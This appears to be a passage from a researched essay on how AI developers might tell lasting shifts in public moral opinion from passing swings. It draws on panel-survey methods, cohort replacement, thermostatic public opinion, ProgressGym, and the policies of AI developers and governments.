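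Permanent lock-in needs something more, such as people mistaking their own opinions, repeated back to them, for new evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of users who consult an AI that learns from them. Each user treats the AI's answer as independent, although it partly repeats what the user told it. The group becomes confident of a false answer and never recovers if the number of users, multiplied by the weight each gives the AI's opinion and the weight the AI gives each of theirs, is above 1. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be just above 0.1.

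The researchers also looked for signs of this loop in records of real conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages fell after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, though in other cases it rose. A feedback loop could explain the falls, but so could a change in who used the models or what they used them for. The range of concepts in a message is also only an indirect measure of moral opinion.

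A deeper limitation of the model of personal assistants is that it assumes *E* is the right set of values for present conditions, so it counts any delay in reaching *E* as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights, and that an attachment to older values might sometimes protect people. If conditions began to reward cruelty, *E* would become cruel, and the model would count an assistant as failing if it slowed its users' shift toward cruel values.

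The same influence can also steady people during a swing. Suppose *E* stays the same while a scandal briefly pushes people away from it. At the default settings, someone without an assistant initially closes 5 percent of the gap per step, compared with 15 percent for someone whose assistant's model still matches *E*. An assistant that learns faster steadies people less, because its model follows the swing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest reducing an assistant's influence and speeding up its learning when the user is far from *E*. But a developer can observe only what people think, not *E*, and so can't tell when to do this.

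### Moral fashion and the missing measure

Robin Hanson doubts that anything reliably moves modern morals towards better values. In *Beware Moral Fashion*, Hanson observes that people gain status by being early to adopt a change that others later copy, so they have a reason to join new trends whether or not the trends are improvements. Fashion has the most influence where people can't agree on how to measure success. Socks have many fashions and screws have few, because engineers agree on what makes a good screw. Hanson thinks morals are more like socks. A fisher who copies a neighbour's methods can check whether the catch improves, but someone who adopts a new moral view has no comparable test.

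Hanson argues that selection used to provide a rough test of a culture's morals. The world once had hundreds of thousands of small, poor cultures, and those whose morals served them badly were more likely to perish from famine, disease or war. Today there are far fewer distinct cultures and they face much less pressure, while morals change faster and activists have high status. Hanson concludes that morals are drifting away from what once kept societies going, with nothing to bring them back.

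The essayist Paul Graham had earlier compared moral fashions to clothing fashions, which vary within limits. If that were right, people could correct for the fashions of their own time by consulting the views of other periods. Hanson replies that a random walk has no fixed centre, so averaging views across periods would not bring people back to one. His tentative remedy is futarchy, a system of government in which betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve an agreed goal. The goal could be as distant as reaching the stars, since speculators would then oppose any policy they thought likely to make civilisation collapse first.

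One reader of the essay objected that moral change doesn't look random and has moved roughly towards utilitarianism, the view that people should promote overall welfare. But Hanson allows that drift can have a direction, and rising wealth could give it one.

A stronger objection is that a culture can survive without being right. It might, for example, outlast its neighbours by enslaving them. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* follows the steps of the argument, including Hanson's use of falling birth rates as a sign of drift, but finds it unclear why drift should count as a problem. In *De-Moralization and the Evolution of Invalid Moral Norms*, Buchanan and Powell propose a different test, by which dropping a moral rule is progress if the rule had no good justification, but not if it had one. By this test, people who drop a baseless taboo because doing so has become fashionable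 have still corrected a mistake.

Hanson also overstates how little people can measure. Supporters of Prohibition in the United States predicted less drunkenness and crime, and Americans could compare those predictions with what happened. Hanson could answer that these results don't decide how much liberty is worth giving up for better health, and that fashion can affect this judgment too. Hanson's argument is therefore more persuasive for changes in how much people value something than for changes that depend on a claim about consequences.

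If Hanson is right, any given shift in moral opinion is more likely to be a passing swing or an error than it would otherwise seem. A developer who accepts this should ask for more evidence before updating an AI's verdicts, especially when nobody can name a result that would show the new view to be mistaken. But the argument doesn't justify freezing the old verdicts, because if morals have been drifting for centuries, the opinions of 2020 are as much a product of fashion as those of 2026.

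### Learning how morals improve

A more ambitious proposal would have an AI learn how moral views develop and aim for the views people are moving toward. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this progress alignment. The proposal assumes that moral beliefs have improved over the centuries, that the improvement followed patterns a program can find in old texts, and that the patterns will continue. If so, an AI that learned them could avoid reinforcing the blind spots of its own time.

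ProgressGym is a set of data, models and tests for trying this out. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, laws, letters and newspapers, nearly all in English. They used a language model to correct scanning errors and put old spellings and foreign passages into modern English. They then trained two versions of Llama 3, Meta's language model, on the texts of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The 18 resulting models stand in for the people of their time.

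To compare the models' values, the researchers took 1,868 questions about moral dilemmas, values and general outlook from existing sources. They expanded the set to 5,104 by varying the questions' form and adding scenarios generated by a language model. They then turned each historical model's answers into 19 scores and measured the similarity of two models as the cosine of the angle between their lists of scores, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

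An AI system then passes through the centuries in order and learns from the answers of each period's model. ProgressGym sets it three tasks:

- **Following:** the system should match the values of the current century.
- **Predicting:** it should come close to the values of later centuries, having seen only the present and the past.
- **Co-evolving:** the system's answers also influence the simulated people, who should still move towards the values of later centuries.

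The simplest method trains the system on the current century's preferences. Two alternatives project those preferences forward. One extends a straight line through the last two centuries to the next century, and the other fits a curve to the last three and looks two centuries ahead. A preference for one answer is coded as +1 and a preference for the opposite answer as −1. If opinion went from −1 to +1, the straight line continues to +3, and the system trains on three copies of the new preference. A single reversal thus produces an unusually strong push in the new direction, which is a problem if the reversal is a passing swing.

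The table gives the scores for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In each case, the system kept what it had learned from earlier centuries.

| Method | Following (maximum 8) | Predicting (maximum 45) | Co-evolving (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the current century | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Project one century along a straight line | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
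| Project two centuries along a curve | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Copying the present beat both forecasting methods at predicting the future. The curve did best at co-evolving, but it led the best copying result by only 0.3 points. That copying result, 38.65, came from training with a reward model instead. Both forecasting methods failed at co-evolving when trained that way, because the training left the system unable to follow instructions. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues call the results exploratory.

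The models may also not represent their centuries well. Their answers on basic moral questions hardly differ from one period to another. The researchers suggest that basic morality may have changed little, but they also acknowledge that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends. One likely reason is that each started as a model already trained on a great deal of modern text. When the researchers asked the thirteenth-century model how God and the king were related, it replied that in many monarchies people often see the king as God's appointee, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject.

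Even with perfect models, the tests would measure moral change, not progress. A system scores higher the closer it comes to the views of later centuries, whatever those views were. A system in the eighteenth century would gain points for anticipating the racial theories of the nineteenth. The researchers say they deliberately made no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but scoring this way assumes that later views are better. The tests also move a century at a time, so they would miss a swing of opinion that lasted only a few years.

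Defenders can answer that other researchers can add tasks and scoring rules to ProgressGym. A researcher could, for example, reward changes that followed the correction of a factual error but not changes that followed censorship. This would be closer to a test of progress, though the researcher would have to decide beforehand what counts as progress. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues also concede that projecting old trends can't produce a new moral idea, and suggest that AI systems might help by reasoning about moral philosophy directly.

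### What developers and governments do

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, the company writes that it doesn't want Claude's ethics to be limited by Anthropic's own mistakes or by those of Claude's time and place. It treats ethics as a subject still under investigation, and hopes that if Claude comes to see further than people do, it will use legitimate argument to help them do the same. The company generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules. Tomašev and colleagues quote its reason, which is that rules "fail to anticipate every situation".

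Anthropic is more cautious about Claude's conduct. It wants Claude to behave conventionally by default and to treat a serious conflict with widely shared norms, such as those against murder and lying, as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. Claude may therefore question the morals of its time but should rarely act against them. This guidance works best for norms that hardly anyone disputes and is less helpful for a norm that most people accepted ten years ago but half of them now reject.

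OpenAI has consulted the public more directly about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people around the world compared possible answers to contested questions, and OpenAI published the results in August 2025. It found that their preferences mostly agreed with the Model Spec and revised some passages where they didn't. The company explained that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. But OpenAI still decided which changes to make, and one consultation can't show whether the opinions it collected will last.

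In January 2025, Meta relaxed its hate-speech rules, which its automated filters help to enforce. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender were out of touch with mainstream discourse, and described the recent US elections as a cultural tipping point. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. One change, which Meta justified by citing political and religious debate, let users allege that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta's Oversight Board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily.

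Of these cases, Meta's comes closest to following current opinion. The company changed its rules two months after an election, when nobody could know whether the public mood would last. Keeping the old rules wouldn't have been neutral either, since Meta had written them in an earlier political climate and they restricted what people could say on divisive questions.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The stated reason is accuracy, not public opinion. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes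 and the Founding Fathers, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a harmful ideology.

People disagree about which moral verdicts are neutral, whereas a historian can check what a pope looked like. Official views can also change quickly. In October 2023, President Biden ordered agencies to make sure that AI advanced equity and didn't worsen discrimination. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

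## Persistence: how long a change lasts and who is changing

The obvious way to tell a lasting change from a passing swing is to wait. If opinion changed because of a scandal or an election, it should drift back within a few years. But a change can last in two senses, and one takes much longer to check than the other.

A change in opinion can last because the average stays where it moved to, or because the individuals who changed their minds keep their new view. If 44 percent of adults object to videos of strangers this year and about 44 percent still do in ten years, the average has persisted, even if many people have switched sides in equal numbers. The average can also move while every individual keeps the same view, because younger generations replace older ones (cohort replacement).

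While a trend is still under way, nobody can tell where the average will settle, but researchers can already resurvey the people who changed early on. If many of them have returned to their old answer two years later, the change is probably less durable than the average makes it look.

### What waiting costs

A developer who relies on the average can build the waiting into the system, by letting each new survey move the system's estimate of opinion only part of the way. Statisticians call this exponential smoothing. If *V*(*t*) is the survey result in year *t* and *M*(*t*) is the system's estimate, the rule is

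*M*(*t*) = (1 − λ)*M*(*t* − 1) + λ*V*(*t*)

where λ is the weight of the newest survey. This is nearly the rule that Tomašev and colleagues gave their simulated assistants, but here the system has no influence on the public.

Suppose opinion rises by *s* points every year. After a while, the estimate also rises by *s* points a year but stays *L* points below opinion. Last year's estimate is then *s* + *L* points below this year's survey result, and the update leaves a fraction 1 − λ of that gap. So *L* = (1 − λ)(*s* + *L*), which gives *L* = *s*(1 − λ)/λ.

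American support for same-sex marriage rose 44 points between 1996 and 2022, or about 1.7 points a year, which can serve as an example of a durable change. American opinion on immigration levels moved 25 points between 2024 and 2025, and a jump of that size that disappeared after a year would be an example of a swing.

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance behind the steady trend | 1.7 points | 6.8 points |
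| The same distance in time | 1 year | 4 years |
| Error in the year of the jump | 12.5 points | 5 points |
| Error three years after the jump | 1.6 points | 2.6 points |

The slower setting cuts the worst error from the swing by more than half but leaves the system four times as far behind the trend. Holding that error to 2.5 points would require a λ of 0.1 and a delay of nine years. The error also fades more slowly at the slower setting, so the yearly errors from the swing add up to 25 points at either setting. Slower updating helps only because a small error is less likely than a large one to push the estimate across the line where a verdict changes.

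No choice of λ avoids this trade-off, because the rule uses only the averages, and a swing in its first year can produce the same average as a durable change.

### Asking the same people three times

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found a way to test for lasting change in individuals with only three interviews. They compare two models of how a person answers the same question over the years. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the one before:

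*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + νₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the answer at interview *t*, and νₜ stands for any new influence since the last interview. Whatever moves the answer also moves the starting point for the next one, so the effect stays. In the settled dispositions model, each answer starts from the person's fixed tendency, *U*:

*y*ₜ = *U* + νₜ

The news can still push an answer up or down, but the push has worn off by the next interview.

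As Kiley points out in *Nobody (really) changes*, either model can produce the same answers from one person, so researchers have to look for patterns across many people. The models differ in which earlier answers help to predict the third one. If people update, the second answer already includes everything useful in the first. If they have settled dispositions, the first and second answers are equally good clues to the same tendency. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimate

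E[*y*₃] = α + φβ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)β*y*₁

where α is a constant, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight that belongs to the second answer. A φ of 0.5 means that both earlier answers count equally, as the settled dispositions model implies. A φ near 1 means that only the more recent one counts, as the updating model implies.

For example, code "posting the video is wrong" as 0 and "it's fine" as 1, and let α be 0.1 and β be 0.8. Someone says it's wrong at the first interview and fine at the second. The predicted chance that this person says it's fine at the third is 0.1 + 0.8φ, which is 50 percent if φ is 0.5 and 90 percent if φ is 1.

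Real answers tend to be closer to the 50 percent case. Kiley and Vaisey describe 2,259 Americans who answered three times whether abortion should be legal after a rape. Between the first and second interviews, 257 changed their answer. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257 (129 people) should have repeated the new answer at the third interview, because the first answer was as likely as the second to be the temporary one. The actual number was 147, and the estimate of φ is 0.62.

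Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This count is a little low, because if some people always kept their new answer and the rest kept it half the time, 37 people would have to be in the first group for the total who kept it to reach 147. But 37 is still under 2 percent of the sample, compared with the 11 percent who had seemed to change sides after two interviews.

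Even so, this question showed more signs of updating than three-quarters of the 183 that Kiley and Vaisey analysed from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The survey interviewed each of three groups three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. Most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 questions, about 40 percent, showed no evidence of updating. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, less than 1 percent of people made a lasting change on most questions, and no more than 5 percent did on any question.

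Gay rights were an exception, with all six questions on the subject showing signs of updating. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to the subject's prominence at the time and to politicians, including President Obama, coming out in favour of same-sex marriage. For a developer, though, prominence is an unreliable sign of lasting change, because passing swings also tend to happen on subjects in the news.

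Vaisey and Kiley's follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), checked the result with a different method. The earlier equation predicts only the third answer, so it gets almost no information from someone who gives the same answer twice and then changes. The newer method fits each model to the averages, spread and correlations of all three answers. It also sets a low bar for the updating model, which can fit best even if only a small share of people make lasting changes.

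Vaisey and Kiley treated each question in each group as a separate data set, which gave 536. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71 percent of them and the updating model in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. Of the questions that all three groups answered, the settled dispositions model fitted better in every group for 69, and the updating model did so for three. Those three were about reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars, not about moral opinions. A gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it, so the gun question is a good check that the method works.

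### What three interviews can miss

The method has a serious limitation. If something moves everyone's answers by the same amount, the constant α absorbs the change and φ stays the same. So φ could be 0.5 whether a shift across the whole public lasts or fades.

This seems to have happened with marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs that people had updated their views on legalization, and concluded that cohort replacement had driven most of the change. But *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Keskintürk, 2024) lists how the same people answered at each interview. The table compares these answers with those on whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion for any reason.

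| | Legal marijuana | Abortion for any reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered three times | 2,148 | 2,344 |
| Supporters at the first interview | 936 (44%) | 1,041 (44%) |
| Supporters at the third interview | 1,085 (51%) | 1,062 (45%) |
| Switched to support by the second interview, and stayed | 115 of 190 (61%) | 115 of 216 (53%) |
| Switched to opposition by the second interview, and stayed | 65 of 136 (48%) | 118 of 217 (54%) |

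On both questions, only slightly more than half of the people who switched kept their new answer, so by that measure the two look alike. But support for legal marijuana rose by 7 points within the panel, which followed the same people, so cohort replacement can't explain the rise. Many people seem to have moved towards support together, which φ is badly suited to detect. A developer therefore needs to look at the panel's averages as well as φ.

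Noise can also hide real change. A careless answer looks just like a temporary change of mind, so it pulls φ towards 0.5. A low φ therefore means the panel contains little evidence of lasting change, but some people may still have changed.

A high φ can mislead in the other direction. The highest value in the 2020 study, 0.95, was for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, in the group whose first two interviews fell on either side of the change of president from Bush to Obama. These people may have applied the same standards to a different president. The subject of a moral question can change in the same way. If phones began to blur strangers' faces automatically, more people might say that posting videos of strangers is fine, without caring any less about privacy. An AI should then accept the blurred videos and keep its old verdict on unblurred ones.

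Even with a good panel, researchers can rarely tell who changed. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, simulated the marijuana panel a million times, varying how many people changed, how far and in which direction they moved, and how reliably they answered. The direction of change was mostly similar across the 911 simulations closest to the real data, and in a typical one about four-fifths of the people who changed moved towards support. But in some of these simulations a large part of the public moved slightly, and in others a small group moved a long way.

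The researchers also tried to identify the people who had changed in simulations where they knew the right answer. They found only 36 to 61 percent of them, depending on the question. They conclude that two interviews can never show whether a person has really changed, and they recommend panels with far more than three interviews.

Longer panels find more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running panels from five countries and found lasting change in adults on 297 of 428 measures. But the average change was small, about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years according to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. For a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, that would be about 3.5 percentage points. They argue that the two camps mostly agree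 on the facts and had been debating whether adults change rather than how much. In their own analysis of 609 questions, change within individuals was common but usually small compared with the lasting differences between people.

A 2026 conference paper, *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, reports a similar result. On several questions in a long British panel, allowing for systematic change in individuals only slightly improved predictions of their answers. A large, sudden move in average opinion on most subjects would therefore not fit how adults usually behave, which is a reason to suspect a passing swing.

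### When the public changes but people don't

If adults seldom make large lasting changes, much of the lasting change in average opinion has to come from cohort replacement. In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, estimates that about 85 percent of this change came from cohort replacement, which suggests that most people who had supported a ban never changed their minds.

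*America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) measured the same thing on a larger scale, using 283 opinions, behaviours and other characteristics that the survey tracked between 1972 and 2018. It follows James Davis, the survey's founder, in calling differences between cohorts the "social climate" and changes within cohorts the "social weather". Differences between cohorts were larger than changes within them for 69 percent of the measures. For same-sex marriage, the two contributed about equally.

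Cohorts mattered less in an analysis of American opinion from 2000 to 2024, reported in PsyPost's *The gender gap in politics*. On nearly every issue, events that moved all generations together explained more of the change than cohorts did. The shorter period may be part of the reason, since fewer generations can turn over in 24 years than in Hout's 46. The mix of questions also differed.

Across eight countries between 1981 and 2020, opinion on subjects that people find hard to discuss, such as abortion, euthanasia and suicide, didn't change more than opinion on easier subjects, but more of the change tended to come from cohort replacement. The difference is modest, and its cause is unclear. People may hold these views more deeply, or they may rarely find out what others think. Either way, developers may have to wait longest for a lasting change on the subjects where a wrong verdict would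 upset people most.

Cohort replacement is slow to start and hard to stop. *Generations and political change* (2025) mentions a comparison with a diesel engine for this reason. In the earlier example, newcomers replaced 15 percent of adults in ten years and moved the average by 6 points. At that pace, a 20-point shift would take more than 30 years.

The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how fast cohort replacement can shift opinion. Even if everyone who left the population held one view and every newcomer held the other, the average could move by only 15 points in a decade. If it moves faster, some people must have changed their answers. American support for legal marijuana rose from about 35 percent in 2006 to nearly 60 percent in less than ten years, so cohort replacement can explain only part of the rise. A developer can apply this test without a panel and use it to identify the shifts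 that need one. A slow shift with a steady gap between young and old is likely to continue, while a fast one could be a passing swing or a lasting change like the one on gay rights.

A forecast based on the gap between generations assumes that young people will keep their views. Kiley and Vaisey found that on a number of questions, including whether companies should make special efforts to hire and promote women, people aged 30 or younger were still changing their views while older people had stopped. A gap between 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds may therefore shrink as the 20-year-olds' views settle. The forecast also assumes that the next generation will resemble today's young people.

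### Objections to persistence as a signal

Evidence that a change has lasted takes years to collect. A panel survey takes about four years to interview the same people three times, and cohort replacement takes decades. If the change is justified, an AI that waits for this evidence gives a wrong verdict in the meantime. A chatbot can reduce the harm by telling users that people disagree, but a content filter can't.

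Wrongs can also persist, as the history of slavery and segregation shows, especially when people's dispositions are settled. Most supporters of the ban on interracial marriage apparently never gave up their view, so a panel survey in 1972 would probably have found them consistent. A developer who relied on persistence would have had good evidence that this opinion was not a passing swing, but nothing to indicate that it was wrong.

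Defenders can reply that persistence is only meant to screen out swings, and that other evidence has to show whether a change is for the better. That is reasonable, but the screen will also reject some good changes, such as France's short-lived first abolition of slavery.

A deeper objection is that generational change may reflect upbringing rather than reasons. If people absorb their moral views before 18 and then keep them, a new majority may show only that schools, parents and entertainment have changed. This matters politically because, of the 224 opinions in Hout's American data, 62 percent became more liberal from the oldest cohorts to the youngest and 5 percent became more conservative. A rule that counted generational change as progress would nearly always side with liberals in this period, whatever the merits of each issue.

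Upbringing shaped the older generation's views too, so if it discredits the new views, it also discredits the old ones. Young people may also be more open to good arguments because they have less invested in the old answer. Vaisey alludes to the saying, usually credited to Max Planck, that science advances one funeral at a time. The fact that some older physicists died unconvinced is no reason to doubt quantum theory. But younger physicists had experiments to examine, and we would have to assess the arguments separately to find out whether younger citizens had anything comparable.

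Updating by adults isn't proof of good reasons either, because Kiley and Vaisey count any move to a new baseline as updating, whatever caused it. Someone who adopts a view to please new friends and then keeps it has updated just as much as someone who changed their mind after weighing the evidence.

Vaisey views slow change more favourably, suggesting that older cohorts may keep a society from overreacting to recent events. In effect, cohort replacement smooths a population's opinion in the same way as an updating rule with a small λ. It has the same drawback, because old opinions can survive long after the conditions that made them sensible have gone. A developer who adds a slow updating rule will therefore be smoothing opinion that is already smooth, and will fall even further behind.

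AI systems could make persistence useless as a signal of lasting moral change. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, ran two randomised experiments in which reading an opinion piece moved people's views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted for at least a month. A chatbot can repeat its verdict every time the subject comes up. Suppose its developers follow a passing swing by mistake, and the chatbot then tells millions of users that posting videos of strangers is fine. The chatbot may keep opinion from swinging back, and the developers will take this as confirmation that they were right to update. Repeating an old verdict can sustain support for it in the same way. The effect could be strongest on teenagers and young adults, who may carry what they learn from the chatbot into later life.

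Developers could test for this by picking some users at random and having the chatbot give them the arguments on each side without a verdict. If the new view lasts equally well in both groups, the chatbot's verdicts probably aren't sustaining it. The comparison would still miss some of the influence, because users who never see a verdict live among people who do.

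## Backlash, reaction to policy and surges after events

Seeing whether a shift in opinion lasts takes years, but a developer can sometimes learn sooner what caused it. Many swings have one of three causes, and each produces a different pattern in survey data.

| Cause | When opinion moves | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic response | When policy changes or another party takes power | Opinion turns back when policy does |
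| Surge after an event | Within days or weeks | Opinion drifts back as news coverage falls |
| Backlash | After a reform, especially where it was unwelcome | Support falls, briefly or for good |

### The public as a thermostat

Someone who turns a thermostat down needs to know only that the room is too warm. In 1995, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed that the public reacts to policy in much the same way. Let *P*\* be the amount of something a person wants from government and *P* the amount the person is getting. The relative preference is

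*R* = *P*\* − *P*

The person asks for more if *R* is positive and for less if it is negative. A change in *P* changes the answer even if the person's ideal, *P*\*, stays the same.

*Beyond the Thermostat*, by Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, illustrates this with an imaginary electorate. On a scale from left to right, Democratic policy is at 30 and Republican policy is at 70. A third of voters have ideals to the left of 30, a third between the parties and a third to the right of 70. Under a Democratic president, only the third on the left wants government to do more. When a Republican takes over, the middle third joins them, and the share who want more rises from 33 to 67 percent. The swing equals the share of voters whose ideals lie between the old policy and the new one.

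Few people follow policy closely enough to react to its details. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021), a later book by the same four political scientists, suggests that people infer the direction of policy from the president's party. For example, Americans saw Barack Obama's health-care law as decidedly liberal, although its central feature, a requirement to buy insurance, came from the conservative Heritage Foundation. So *P* is policy as people perceive it, and opinion can turn even when government has done very little.

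Waiting a set number of years can fail to rule out swings of this kind. A party often holds the White House for eight years, and opinion may move against it the whole time. Several annual surveys in a row would then show a shift in the same direction, which the next change of government could undo. Developers should check whether a shift has survived a change of governing party, as well as how many years it has lasted.

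### Immigration from 2024 to 2026

Gallup regularly asks Americans whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay at its present level, and whether it is good or bad for the country. The percentages below come from Gallup's *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* (2025) and *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
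| Want less immigration, all adults | 55 | 30 | 29 |
| Want less immigration, Republicans | 88 | 48 | 48 |
| Immigration is a good thing, all adults | 64 | 79 | 73 |
| Immigration is a good thing, Republicans | 39 | 64 | 50 |

Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, illegal border crossings fell sharply and the government suspended refugee programmes. The thermostatic model can explain the 25-point drop even if nobody's preferred level of immigration changed. It requires only that about a quarter of adults wanted less immigration than they saw in 2024, but not less than they saw in 2025. The model also fits the larger shift among Republicans, many of whom had just got the policy they wanted.

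The share wanting less immigration was about 30 percent in 2021, before concern began to rise. The 2025 result was a return to that level after a swing that had built for years and peaked at 55 percent in 2024. A developer who changed an AI's verdict to match the 2024 majority would have done so just before that majority disappeared.

The thermostatic model doesn't so easily explain why the share of people calling immigration a "good thing" also rose, by 15 points in a year. That question involves no comparison with current policy, so people with fixed ideals should have kept giving the same answer. People may have kept the same standards but thought of crowds at the border when asked about "immigration" in 2024 and of legal workers in 2025. Another possibility is that Republicans felt better about the country's immigration once their own party was in charge of it.

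Neither explanation fits the 2026 survey well. Trump was still president, and the share of Republicans who wanted less immigration hadn't changed, yet the share who called immigration a good thing fell by 14 points. Gallup suggests that shifting political messages have contributed to the recent swings. Answers can swing even when the question doesn't mention current policy.

Answers to questions about definite policies were steadier. Support for deporting all immigrants in the country illegally fell from 47 to 38 percent between 2024 and 2025, and support for giving them a path to citizenship rose from 70 to 78 percent, then slipped to 75. By contrast, support for hiring more Border Patrol agents, another question about more or less of something, fell from 76 to 49 percent in two years. The pattern isn't perfect, since support for expanding the border wall fell by only 8 points in the first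 of those years. But a majority supported a path to citizenship throughout, so a developer following the majority would have had no reason to change that verdict.

The same problem affects the labels used to train an AI. A label on "The country should admit fewer immigrants" can go out of date as soon as the country admits fewer, even if nobody has changed their mind. A label stays meaningful for longer if the statement gives a number or describes a rule.

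### Which issues follow the thermostat

Atkinson and colleagues divide political issues into three types. On party-cue issues, such as taxes and health care, Democrats and Republicans regularly take opposite sides, so people can infer the direction of policy from the president's party. People can't infer it this way on issues without steady party cues, such as space exploration and national parks. On cultural-shift issues, people's ideals change, usually after a social movement or a major event, and younger generations carry the change further. The researchers' three examples are equal rights for Black people, women and gay people.

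To test this scheme, Coggins and colleagues combined 364 survey questions, asked a total of 7,693 times, into 66 series, each tracking how liberal public opinion was on one subject. They calculated how much each series changed from year to year and reversed the sign in years with a Republican president, so a 1-point move to the right under a Democrat and a 1-point move to the left under a Republican both count as −1. If the average of these changes is negative, opinion tends to move away from the president's party, as the thermostatic model predicts.

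| Type of issue | Series tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Party-cue issues | 21 | 20 averages below zero, about half of them significantly |
| Issues without steady party cues | 10 | 4 averages below zero, none significantly |
| Cultural shifts | 3 | No average significantly different from zero |

Opinion on the economy typically moved away from the president's party by only about 0.8 points a year, or 6 points over two terms. The three equality series instead moved in a liberal direction by 0.35 to 0.68 points a year, whichever party was in power.

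In the equality series, people of all ages changed their views. Among people born in the same period, support for women having an equal role with men rose by about 0.63 points a year between 1972 and 2008, or nearly 23 points in total. Kiley and Vaisey's finding that adults rarely change their minds for good doesn't rule this out, because the rise comes to only 2.5 points over a four-year panel, and their measure is poor at detecting a small movement that everyone shares.

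The test is weaker evidence about cultural shifts than about party-cue issues, because a result near zero doesn't rule out a thermostatic response. For Black civil rights, the average is −0.10 points a year with a margin of error of about 0.3, so the true figure could be about as large as the −0.41 for business regulation, which counted as thermostatic. The researchers also mention signs of a thermostatic response on race underneath the longer trend.

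A developer would also need to know an issue's type in advance, and Coggins and colleagues admit that they have no formal way to classify issues. They relied on judgment, though they say they didn't base the classification on their results. Some issues don't clearly fit their assigned type. The researchers count abortion as a party-cue issue, but also mention it as a rare example of opinion that hardly changes. They expected trade unions to behave like a party-cue issue and found no sign of it, perhaps because the parties had mostly stopped fighting over unions.

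A developer can fairly easily check whether the parties are currently on opposite sides of an issue. Recognising a cultural shift early is much harder, because the evidence for one is a trend that has already lasted for decades. All three examples also moved in a liberal direction, and they come from one country in one period. They don't show that lasting changes are usually liberal, and a developer who treated them as a template could easily miss a lasting change in the other direction.

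### The surge of 2020

On 25 May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and protests spread across the United States. *Views of Race, Policing and Black Lives Matter* (Horowitz, Cox and Hurst, 2025) describes Pew Research Center surveys in which 67 percent of American adults supported the Black Lives Matter movement that June. Support fell to 55 percent by September and was 51 percent in 2023 and 52 percent in early 2025.

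If support was going to settle at roughly 52 percent, it was 15 points above that level in June and 3 points above it in September. The excess shrank by four-fifths in about three months, halving every five or six weeks. A developer who waited until autumn before acting on the June figure would have avoided most of the error.

Views of the police followed a similar path. In June 2020, 65 percent of adults said the police did only a fair or poor job of treating racial and ethnic groups equally, at least 10 points more than in 2016, but ratings had improved by 2023. For *Attitudes about police and race in the United States 2020–2021*, Vitro, Clark and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five rounds between June 2020 and October 2021. Attitudes became more favourable to the police by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with larger increases among Black people and Democrats.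 The surveys started after George Floyd's killing, so they can't show whether attitudes fully recovered. But the researchers note that confidence in the police recovered within a few years of the beating of Rodney King in 1991 and the police killings of 2014 and 2015.

Primbs, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of the 2020 BLM Protests on Racial Bias*, analyzed daily results from up to 428,855 White Americans who took an online test of implicit bias in 2020. The test measures how much faster people sort words and faces when Black faces share a key with negative words than when they share one with positive words. Average bias fell by 0.08 to 0.15 standard deviations soon after the protests began, depending on how many weeks the researchers compared. It then rose at a rate that would cancel the drop in roughly three to eight months. Some of the change could reflect shifts in who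 chose to take the test, although the researchers adjusted for age, gender and some characteristics of each state.

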